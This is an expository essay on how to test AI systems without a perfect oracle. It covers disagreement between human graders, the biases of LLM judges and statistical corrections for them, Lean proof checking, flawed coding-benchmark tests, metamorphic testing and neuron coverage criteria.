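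The TASTE benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that passed both filters. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions. Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy on these pairs at 77 per cent, where accuracy is how often other researchers' scores favour the same proposal as the benchmark's label. The filters make the labels more reliable but remove most of the choices a research manager would face. On the unfiltered comparisons, one expert's preference is almost no help in predicting another's.

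### Mistakes and real disagreements

The recorded discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. A language model sorted the causes into categories. In 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6 per cent both found the text confusing, and in 9 per cent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. So better writing and more careful reading might remove about a third of the disagreements.

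Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. An experiment might settle those one day, but the graders have to decide now. In 21 per cent of cases, the researchers gave different weights to a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility. Nobody made a mistake there, and no experiment would tell them which weights to use. (Unclear questions accounted for 5 per cent and other reasons for the remaining 19.)

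Testers commonly settle disagreements between graders by majority vote. This works well when the disagreements come from mistakes. If three graders each get the right verdict 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time. But when graders disagree because their standards differ, the vote only shows which standard was more common among the people the tester happened to hire.

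Even a single grader can sometimes reasonably give the same item more than one rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. The item may lack context, or the instructions may define a word such as "toxic" incompletely. Most rating tasks nevertheless use forced choice, which requires the grader to pick one option. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a response set, which contains every option the grader considers reasonable.

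Suppose 100 raters judge whether a summary of the hospital letter omits something Mum needs to know. The summary leaves out the warning about coughing up blood. Ten raters think only "yes" is reasonable, 60 think only "no" is, and 30 accept both because the answer depends on who is looking after her. If those 30 have to choose and split evenly, there are 25 votes for "yes" and 75 for "no". The votes and the majority label, "no", would be the same if 25 raters firmly believed "yes", 75 firmly believed "no", and nobody accepted both.

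A hospital might want to withhold any summary that at least a third of raters could reasonably call incomplete. It should then withhold the summary in the first case, where 40 raters accept "yes", and release it in the second, where only 25 do. The votes can't tell it which case it is in. In symbols, let θ_yes and θ_both be the shares of raters who accept only "yes" and who accept both options, and let a be the share of the undecided who pick "yes" when forced. Then

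share voting yes = θ_yes + a · θ_both

The tester sees only the left-hand side, and infinitely many combinations on the right produce the same number. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that forced choices reveal the distribution of response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that graders have instructions for what to do when several options seem reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, testers can add "maybe" and tell graders to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. This doesn't settle what Mum needs to know, but it lets the tester see how often graders found both answers reasonable.

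### How well model judges match people

Human grading is slow and expensive, so many testers use a model judge and check it against a smaller set of human labels. The results vary widely with the task. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) mentions work by Kumar and colleagues in which model judges were better than crowdworkers at judging empathy in text chats. It also lists model judges' known biases towards longer responses, confident responses, responses in a particular position and their own writing. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that a judge can give the same item a different score when rating it again.

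TASTE is a much harder task. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, compared with the estimated 77 per cent for humans. The other leading models scored from about 41 per cent upwards, and none was distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 did better when it thought for longer, and scored only 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the models' stated probabilities moved by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original research question, despite instructions in the rubric not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

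These scores measure agreement with ten particular people, which may not be the same as good judgment. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before their discussions, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the post about *TASTE* on the LessWrong forum thought that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids expert labels by scoring experimental results. A model is given a fixed research problem and designs a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent runs. The score depends on how far the research gets with a given amount of computing. Twenty-four human experts attempted the same eight tasks, with at least two experts per task, and the best attempt on each task set the human baseline. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline (95 per cent confidence interval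 1.15 to 4.37).

The TasteVal result shows that models can do well on a form of research judgment when their answers are checked against what actually happened. It doesn't show that Fable 5 was right where the TASTE experts disagreed with it, because the two benchmarks test different models and different parts of research, and someone who runs projects well may still be bad at choosing them. Low agreement with experts could reflect poor judgment in the model, noise in the labels or different priorities, and the TASTE score alone isn't enough to tell these apart.

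Choosing a judge by its agreement with human labels can also go wrong if the labels come from forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models, all since superseded, on 11 rating tasks. On a task about toxic comments, the standard method ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh. When they used response sets instead, Mistral Small came first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30 per cent worse at matching human decisions about which comments to filter.

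However, the existing data contained only forced choices from the human raters. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", and they tried a range of values based on the models' own behaviour. The reversal is therefore plausible, but it was not measured from what those raters thought. The researchers did measure how much the judges varied. On one task about the fluency of summaries, the chance that a judge which had picked the negative option would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

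### The arithmetic of an imperfect judge

Even a judge that rarely makes mistakes can greatly overstate the failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's responses are real failures, and that the judge catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of acceptable responses. Out of 10,000 responses, the judge flags 95 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 acceptable responses. That makes 590 flags, or 5.9 per cent of all responses, and only 95 of those flags, about 16 per cent, are correct. In the study by Moshood and colleagues, reviewers confirmed an even smaller share of the apparent failures they checked.

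Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches, f the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags, and q the share of all responses that it flags. Then

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

and solving for p gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01, which recovers the true rate. Testers can get good values for s and f only by running the judge on responses that resemble the ones under test and already have trustworthy labels. Small errors in these values can change the result a lot. If the tester believes the judge's false-alarm rate is 5 per cent but it is really 6, the corrected failure rate comes out at 2.1 per cent, about double the true rate. If it is really 4 per cent, the corrected rate is slightly below zero.

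Arawjo recommends a related method called prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias directly from a random sample of the responses under test. In its simplest form:

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on everything + (people's pass rate on the sample − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 80 per cent of 1,000 responses. People label a random sample of 100 and pass 74, while the judge passes 82 of the same 100. The corrected rate is 80 + (74 − 82) = 72 per cent. More refined versions of this correction give the judge's scores less weight when those scores correlate weakly with the human labels.

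The sample has to be random. If people label only the responses that look suspicious, they measure the judge's bias only on those responses. The benefit is also modest. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels, then human labels on n of the N responses give about the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)) labels without a judge. With ρ² = 0.4, which Arawjo treats as the minimum that makes a judge worthwhile, the 100 labels in the example are equivalent to about 156.

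Many researchers skip the correction once they have shown that their judge agrees well with people. Arawjo's simulations suggest that this can be a serious mistake. He measured how often an uncorrected judge produces a statistically significant difference between two systems when none exists. For scores on a five-point scale, the risk of such a false finding was highest when agreement, on several common measures, was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". With pass-or-fail scores, a higher kappa reduced the risk but did not remove it.

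One likely reason is that a judge can match human scores closely and still be consistently biased. Suppose people like two chatbots equally, but one writes longer answers. A judge that closely copies human scores but adds a fifth of a point for length will agree very well with people. Over a thousand responses, its scores will also show a clear win for the chatbot that writes longer answers.

Both corrections treat the human labels as the truth. More careful graders can reduce mistakes in the labels, but where competent graders disagree, there may be no true label to correct towards. Suppose one grader fails 6 out of 100 summaries, and a second fails 20 because she counts every missing warning sign as a failure. The judge's values for s and f then depend on which grader it is compared with, so the tester can calculate two corrected failure rates. Each may accurately predict how one of the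 graders would label the whole set. Labelling another thousand summaries would make both estimates more precise but would not bring them closer together.

### When a rough grader is good enough

Testers can reply that an oracle only has to be reliable enough for the decision at hand. Although the share of responses flagged by the judge in the example above is useless as an estimate of the 1 per cent failure rate, the judge is still very useful for finding failures. A person who reads the 590 flagged responses will find 95 of the 100 real failures. Without the judge, they would have to read nearly all of the 10,000 responses to find as many.

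Disagreement doesn't have to prevent a decision either. Suppose several competent graders all accept 90 per cent of a model's responses, all reject 6 per cent, and disagree about the other 4. Then the pass rate lies between 90 and 94 per cent, whichever grader's standard we adopt. A hospital that requires 85 per cent can go ahead without settling any of the disputes. If it required 92 per cent, the decision would depend on how they were settled. Sifakis asks for graders with unambiguous criteria, but a hospital with the lower requirement doesn't need them, at least for the tested prompts. The reliability of the range depends on the choice of graders, and ten researchers from one fellowship programme and one research centre may not represent every reasonable view of AI safety.

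Guerdan and colleagues argue that when a decision depends on disputed responses, the person who will use the results should choose how to treat them. For example, a moderator might filter any comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading, because she thinks letting abuse through is worse than removing a harmless remark. Her rule leaves the meaning of "toxic" open, but graders can apply it and other people can criticise it.

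A weak judge can still rank two models correctly if its errors don't depend on which model wrote the response. Suppose model A's response is better than model B's on 70 per cent of prompts, and the judge picks the better response only 60 per cent of the time, whichever model wrote it. The judge will prefer A on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54 per cent of prompts. That badly understates A's lead, but with enough prompts the tester can be confident of the order. If the judge's errors favour B's style, for instance because B writes longer answers, the order can reverse, and extra prompts will only make the tester more confident in the wrong model. Arawjo gives an example with a real judge that had reached "substantial agreement" with people. The researchers in his scenario combined several judges, kept a separate validation set and had two people score a random subset, but the uncorrected scores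 still showed a highly significant difference that didn't exist.

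## Tasks and relations that can be specified exactly

Testers can avoid disputes between graders by choosing tasks that don't need a grader. Sifakis's exception for language with rigorous semantics covers programming languages and formal logic, in which fixed rules determine what each expression means. Many requests in plain English also have a part that a program can check.

### Instructions that a program can check

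Suppose a user asks for a summary of at most 100 words. Part of the property is then

P(x, y): y contains at most 100 words

A few lines of code can check whether a response stays within a word limit, once somebody has decided whether "follow-up" is one word or two. Code can also check whether a response is valid JSON (a standard data format) or ends with a given sentence. Such checks leave out everything else the user wanted, so a response on the wrong topic could still pass. The haiku in Guo and Wolfe's test is a borderline case. A program can count the lines, but it needs a pronunciation dictionary to count the syllables, and English speakers differ over whether "fire" has one syllable or two.

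For a few tasks, a program can check the whole property. If x is a list of numbers to sort, then

P(x, y): y is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as x, each the same number of times

Without the second condition, an empty list would pass. The condition also matters in practice. In *Empirical Computation*, Tang, Liu and Böhme (2025) asked Gemma 4, a fairly small Google model, to sort lists of random numbers and found that it sometimes dropped numbers, repeated them or added new ones.

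An exact property doesn't tell testers which cases to try. When Tang and colleagues wrote the numbers out as English words, the model sorted more than 95 per cent of 20-number lists correctly. With German words it almost never succeeded in 50 trials. A tester who tried only English would have had a perfect oracle and a very misleading score. (The model ran in its default mode here. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, it solved more than 90 per cent of the problems written in digits, whatever their size within the range tested.)

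But if P is easy to compute, users can check every answer. Someone who needs a list sorted can check the result and ask again if it fails, without knowing how well the model sorts other lists. Test results are then useful only for predicting how often users will have to ask again.

### Proofs checked in Lean

The same approach works for much harder problems in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If x is a formal statement and y is a proposed proof, then

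P(x, y): the kernel accepts y as a proof of x

Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, in theory only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents. Nobody has to grade the proof for clarity or tone.

An accepted proof is more informative than a failed attempt. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) treats a language model as a prover that finds a proof of a true statement with some probability. For a false statement, the probability is zero because the checker in Rocq, a system similar to Lean, would reject any attempt. If the model finds no proof, the statement may be false, or the model may have failed to find a proof that exists.

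On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 problems. According to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Mathematicians have to check the other roughly 400 by reading them. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned in its release notes that some of the results without formal proofs might contain errors.

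OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. A kernel rejects a proof with a wrong sign, but a human reader can easily miss it. The withdrawals are weak evidence of how common such errors are. They came from a single mistake, and since 55 per cent of the manuscripts had no Lean code, a mistake in a randomly chosen manuscript would probably have been in one of those anyway.

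The kernel checks only the formal statement, and cannot tell whether that statement matches the theorem that a mathematician had in mind. Consider the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A correct formal version would be:

for every n there is a p > n such that p is prime and p + 2 is prime

Now suppose that whoever translates the conjecture into Lean writes this instead:

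for every n there is a p > n such that, if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime

In logic, an "if" claim is true whenever its condition is false. So p = 2n + 4 always works, because it is an even number greater than 2 and therefore not prime. The kernel will correctly accept this very short proof because the statement it proves is true, but that statement is not the twin prime conjecture.

If t is the theorem in ordinary mathematical language, the property that people care about is therefore

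P(t, x, y): x expresses t, and the kernel accepts y as a proof of x

Sometimes a model writes both the formal statement and its proof, and only the proof can be checked exactly. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a prover, built by the startup Axiom Math, that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then develops the proof. Someone still has to compare the translation with the original problem. That is usually far less work than reading the proof, since the statement and its definitions may fill one page and the proof hundreds.

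Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports such mismatches in an audit of the 26 Lean files behind one website. The audit was based on four questions from the Xena Project post: whether the file compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms (an author who adds a false axiom can prove anything), whether a second kernel also accepts it, and whether it proves what the page claims. Software can answer the first three. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the website claimed more than the files proved.

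Kernels can also have bugs, and AI agents are very good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that after bugs were found in Lean's kernel in August 2026, its developers began to ship four additional kernels that can recheck a proof. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency, which assumes that set theory is consistent. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that the Lean community used this kernel to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. A false proof now gets through only if several independent programs wrongly accept it. But extra kernels can't detect a mistranslated theorem, because they all check the same formal statement.

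### Code and its tests

Programming languages have rigorous semantics too, but people usually ask for code in English. Testers commonly replace the request with a set of tests T:

P(x, y): program y passes every test in T

This leaves out the inputs T doesn't cover and qualities such as readability. It can also include requirements that weren't in the request.

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard coding benchmark, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a patch. Hidden tests then check that the patch fixes the fault and doesn't break anything else. Three software engineers reviewed each task before the benchmark came out.

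OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a further audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required particular implementation details. One test file, for instance, imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned, so valid patches that used another name failed. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functionality that the task didn't mention. One task described a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three.

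The 138 tasks weren't a random sample, because they were the ones o3 didn't solve reliably. The flawed ones make up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 tasks that o3 did solve reliably. Auditing failures is a good way to find tests that reject correct patches, but finding tests that accept bad patches requires auditing passes too.

Researchers asked four active maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 tasks. Nearly all of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68 per cent of the human patches, so the researchers divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, which turned a raw rate of 34 per cent into 50 per cent.

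Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when the tests did. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke other parts of the code or didn't properly fix the fault. The five models dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer normally would, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what current models can do.

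The figure of 68 per cent is also a reason for caution about using the maintainers as an oracle, because they rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had once approved. "Good enough to merge" is therefore not an exact property either.

OpenAI first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while a review led by AI agents counted 200. For 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests would pass an incomplete fix. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3 per cent, so on that estimate they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

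### Disagreement between programs

If nobody has written good tests, testers can compare the outputs of several programs written for the same task. Weyuker's pseudo-oracle worked this way but needed a second team of programmers, whereas a language model can write ten versions in a few minutes.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned the idea into a measurement. Let A and B be two programs that a model writes independently for a task, let X be a random input, and let f be the correct function. The model's error E and its incoherence I on that task are

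E = probability that A(X) ≠ f(X)

I = probability that A(X) ≠ B(X)

Testers can estimate I without knowing f. If A and B give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong. The probability of a disagreement is therefore no greater than the probability that A is wrong plus the probability that B is wrong, and each of those is E. So

I ≤ 2E

If the programs disagree on 20 per cent of inputs, the error is at least 10 per cent. If they never disagree, the inequality gives no information about the error, because a model that writes the same wrong program every time has an incoherence of 0 and may have an error of 1.

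Valentin and colleagues tried this with 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and software ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. When a model had made errors on a task, its programs disagreed 69 per cent of the time on MBPP and 66 per cent on HumanEval. On tasks where the programs always agreed, the average error was still 19 per cent on MBPP and 5 per cent on HumanEval, compared with 30 and 11 per cent over all tasks.

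When the researchers raised GPT-4o's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, from 0.2 to 1, the share of faulty MBPP tasks they detected rose from 54 to 81 per cent. Ranking the 16 models by incoherence also gave almost the same order as ranking them with the reference programs, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Testers may therefore not need an oracle to compare models on small programming tasks, but this may not hold for large projects.

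The method never raises a false alarm if each input has exactly one correct output. A request in English may allow more than one. If a user asks for a program that rounds to the nearest whole number, one version may round 2.5 to 3 and another may round it to 2, as Python does. Both are defensible readings of the request. The method fails completely for summaries, as the pseudo-oracle did.

### Metamorphic relations

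Testers can also change the input and compare the new output with the old one. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the outputs should relate when the input changes in a known way. For a program f that squares numbers, one such relation is f(x) = f(−x). If f returns 49 for 7 and 48 for −7, a tester can tell that the program is wrong without knowing what 7² is.

In general, the relation has an input part R_i and an output part R_o:

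if R_i(x₁, x₂), then R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂))

In the earlier hospital letter example, the source input x₁ is the letter followed by the question "In which month is the second scan?" A program makes the follow-up input x₂ by adding an irrelevant sentence to the letter, such as "The car park is closed on Sundays." The month should stay the same, so R_o is f(x₁) = f(x₂). If the model answers "March" to the first prompt and "May" to the second, at least one answer is wrong. The program doesn't need the right answer, so it can run the same test on thousands of unlabelled letters.

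In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 such relations for 24 language tasks. They ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all now superseded, in about 560,000 tests. These tests covered answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relationship between two people or things.

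On average, the models violated a relation in 18 per cent of tests. The rate ranged from 0 to 80 per cent depending on the relation. Across models, it ranged from 14 per cent for GPT-4 to 21 per cent for Hermes 2. In one test, GPT-4 had to judge whether a description of a man playing implied that he was performing. It correctly answered that the text didn't settle this, since he could have been playing at home. When the researchers paraphrased the input, GPT-4 answered that he was performing.

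The three researchers then examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62 per cent to be real faults and 38 per cent to be false alarms. Because they took equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, the false-alarm rate over all violations could be higher or lower.

Most of the false alarms came from changes to the input that altered too much or too little. In one case, software meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review can legitimately raise its sentiment score. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, but a program that measures similarity of meaning may treat "son" and "successor" as different answers.

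The squaring program doesn't have this problem, because −x is exactly defined. In language, somebody has to judge whether two inputs mean the same thing, and testers had hoped to avoid judging meaning. Even adding a supposedly irrelevant sentence in the hospital example can change the correct answer, for instance if the program adds "The scanning department is closed in March". Moshood and colleagues had this problem with their reworded harmful requests, many of which were no longer harmful.

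The judgment is often easier than grading a response, though. A person can inspect a pair of inputs once and reuse it to test any number of models. Some relations need very little judgment. Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, tested models that translate code between programming languages against 38 properties, most of which compare several runs. In one, the tester renames a function's parameter before translation, and the translated function should still have the same number of parameters. Renaming a parameter consistently doesn't change what a function computes, so the input relation is exact. For English, Cho and colleagues found that changing the capitalisation of a question gave relatively few false alarms on several tasks, although even this can change a word's meaning, as when "Polish" becomes "polish".

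A violation may also have nothing to do with the change to the prompt. Cho and colleagues ran every failing test nine more times, and only 28 per cent failed in all ten runs. In some of the rest, the model would probably have given varying answers to the original prompt too.

Passing tells a tester less than failing. A program that returns the absolute value of x instead of its square satisfies f(x) = f(−x) for every number. Language models often behave in a similar way. Because Cho and colleagues had used labelled data, they could check the models' answers to the source inputs:

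| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The source answer was wrong in about 37 per cent of tests, and the relation held in nearly three-quarters of those. Some of the "wrong" answers were acceptable alternatives to the single label in the data. In another 11 per cent of tests, the source answer was correct but the relation failed, which often indicates a fault in the follow-up answer that the labels would not have revealed. Metamorphic tests are therefore an easy way to find faults that labelled tests don't detect, but a high pass rate shows mainly that the model is consistent.

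### Verified regions and the sentences inside them

All of these comparisons still cover only a finite number of inputs. For some networks, researchers can prove that a relation holds for infinitely many inputs. Most of this work concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a few categories, rather than models that write free text.

*NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that has to disclose that it isn't human when a user asks. A classifier first has to recognise the question, which people may phrase as "Are you a Robot?", "Am i texting to a real human?" or in many other ways. An embedding function E turns each sentence s into a list of numbers, which is a point in a high-dimensional space. The network N then assigns a category to that point.

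The engineer marks out a region S of the space, for instance a small ball around the point for "Are you a Robot?" A verification program then tries to prove that the network puts every point in the region into the right category c:

proved: N(v) = c for every point v in S

wanted: N(E(s)) = c for every sentence s that asks whether the chatbot is human

The proof covers infinitely many points, but usually only a tiny fraction of them correspond to sentences. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap. A verified ball may contain no sentence apart from the one at its centre, in which case the proof establishes no more than a test of that sentence would. If the engineer enlarges the ball to include more sentences, the proof is more likely to fail.

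The region can also include sentences with a different meaning. When Casadio and colleagues had a language model rephrase a user's question about whether the chatbot was human, one result was a different question, "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If its point lies inside the region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it. People can't easily check a region for such mistakes, because there is no general way to turn a point back into a sentence.

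Regions based on meaning work better than plain balls. Casadio and colleagues generated many rewordings of a sentence and drew a box around their points, rotating the box to fit closely. The verifier succeeded on more of these boxes than on the balls, and the boxes also captured more unseen sentences with the right meaning. But the quality of a box depends on the rewordings inside it, and the researchers used human evaluation and automatic measures of similarity to remove bad ones.

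## Coverage measured inside the model

Boxes drawn around rewordings can only contain sentences similar to those that somebody thought to generate. Programmers partly fix gaps of this kind by running their tests, finding the parts of the program that never ran, and writing new tests to reach them. This is called structural coverage, and researchers have tried to apply it to neural networks by counting neurons instead of lines of code.

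### Lines, branches and conditions

Here is the faulty car controller again, written as code. It now also stops the car if the distance sensor reports an error.

```
v = 20
if d < 36:                      # should be 40
    v = d / 2
if d < 10 or sensor_error:
    v = 0
```

Statement coverage is the share of executable lines that the tests run. A single test with d = 5 and a working sensor runs all five lines. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, requires each "if" condition to be both true and false at least once across the tests. The first test makes both conditions true, and a second test with d = 80 makes both false.

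Neither test includes a sensor error, so both would pass even if the programmer had forgotten to check for one. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter, because the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself. Adding a third test, with d = 80 and a sensor error, achieves MC/DC in this example. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) notes that the US aviation standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software.

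Finding an unexecuted line is useful because tests can't reveal a fault in code they never run. If a tester tries only 20 and 80 metres, the last line never runs, and it could set the speed to 10 without anyone noticing. The tester can also read the condition above that line to see which inputs would reach it.

An executed line is much weaker evidence. The three tests achieve full MC/DC and the controller passes them all, but it still drives too fast at 37 metres. If the tester had used 37 instead of 80, coverage would have been the same and the controller would have failed, so this measure isn't reproducible in the sense defined earlier. Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If the car should slow down on ice and the programmer forgot about ice, no unexecuted line will show the omission.

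### How well code coverage predicts fault detection

Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random test sets from the tests that came with five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They used software to plant small faults in the programs, for example by changing a constant or reversing a condition, and counted how many faults each test set detected.

Test sets with higher coverage detected more faults, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. But a larger test set usually covers more code and detects more faults, so the researchers then compared sets of the same size. The correlations dropped to low or moderate. For Joda Time, a date library, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage did.

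Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, later criticised this method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*. They argue that size and coverage are too closely linked for correlations to separate their effects, and that nobody writes tests by drawing a fixed number at random. For each of 231 real faults, they built test sets by adding a test only if it raised coverage. On average, these sets were more likely to detect the fault than random sets of the same size. But when they reduced a set that detected the fault to a smaller one with full coverage, the smaller set often missed the fault.

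Coverage is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing the next test, but a poor measure of a finished test set's quality. Coverage inside a neural network should not be expected to do more.

### Neuron coverage

Line counts are almost useless for a network, because nearly every input runs the same code. What varies is the activity of the neurons, small units that each combine the numbers they receive into one output. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

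NC(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for some x in T) / (total number of neurons)

DeepXplore tried ten randomly chosen inputs on each of 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. The inputs ran all of the code every time, but never activated more than 34 per cent of a network's neurons above a threshold of 0.75.

As a toy example, take a network that receives two numbers a and b between 0 and 1 and should answer "yes" if a is larger. It has four neurons, and the tester tries two inputs:

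| Neuron | Output for (0.9, 0.2) | Output for (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ = max(0, a − b) | 0.7 | 0 |
| h₂ = max(0, b − a) | 0 | 0.2 |
| h₃ = max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| h₄ = max(0, 1 − a − b) | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0, the tests cover h₁, h₂ and h₃, so neuron coverage is 3/4. At 0.5, they cover only h₁, so coverage is 1/4. Neither threshold is the correct one. Line coverage doesn't need a threshold, because a line of code either runs or doesn't.

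DeepXplore is also the name of a program that searches for new tests by altering an input step by step. It tries to activate uncovered neurons and to make several networks built for the same task disagree. In one case, slightly darkening a road image made a steering network turn right into a guard rail instead of left. On handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues ran the search three times with the coverage goal and three times without. With the goal, the program found 10 to 14 per cent fewer disagreements, but the images differed from the originals by 7 to 30 per cent more. Pei and colleagues considered this worthwhile, because many of the extra disagreements could come from the same fault.

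### Later variants and early doubts

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, express the later criteria in one general formula. A criterion divides the network into a set U of units, and a function φ turns each unit's outputs on the test set, f(u, T), into a coverage value:

coverage(T) = Σ φ(f(u, T)) / |U|, summed over all units u in U

For plain neuron coverage, each unit is one neuron, and φ is 1 if any output exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Other criteria use different units or a different φ, and some leave out the division.

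| Unit | Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | K-multisection | How many of k equal sections of the neuron's range in training the tests reach |
| Single neuron | Boundary; strong activation | Outputs outside the training range; outputs above it |
| Neurons within a layer | Combinatorial | On-off patterns in small groups of neurons |
| Neurons within a layer | NLC | How strongly neurons vary, alone and together |
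| Neurons across layers | Sign-sign | Whether a change of sign in one neuron alone can change the sign of a neuron in the next layer |
| Neurons across layers | Path | On-off patterns along chains of neurons |
| Neurons across layers | Causality-aware | Connections whose influence is detectable in the test data |

Sign-sign coverage belongs to a group of criteria that, according to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), were inspired by MC/DC. The number of neuron combinations grows quickly with layer size. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs, each with four on-off patterns, so there are almost two million patterns to track.

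As early as 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues asked in a paper's title whether neuron coverage was a meaningful measure for testing deep networks. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) reports the suspicion that increasing coverage may not be a sensible goal when generating tests. Full coverage can also be easy to reach. For three small digit classifiers, DeepXplore activated every neuron outside the fully connected layers in less than eight seconds, starting from nine images.

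### Testing the criteria on language models

Most of this work concerned images, but Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on language models built on the transformer, the design behind current chatbots. Their six models, released between 2018 and 2023, ranged from ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, to LLaMA, with 7 billion. The models sorted news by topic and judged the sentiment of film reviews, whether two questions meant the same thing, and whether one sentence followed from another. Some also translated and summarised texts. For each neuron, the researchers averaged the output over all the words or word fragments in the input, so a strong response to one word could disappear in the average.

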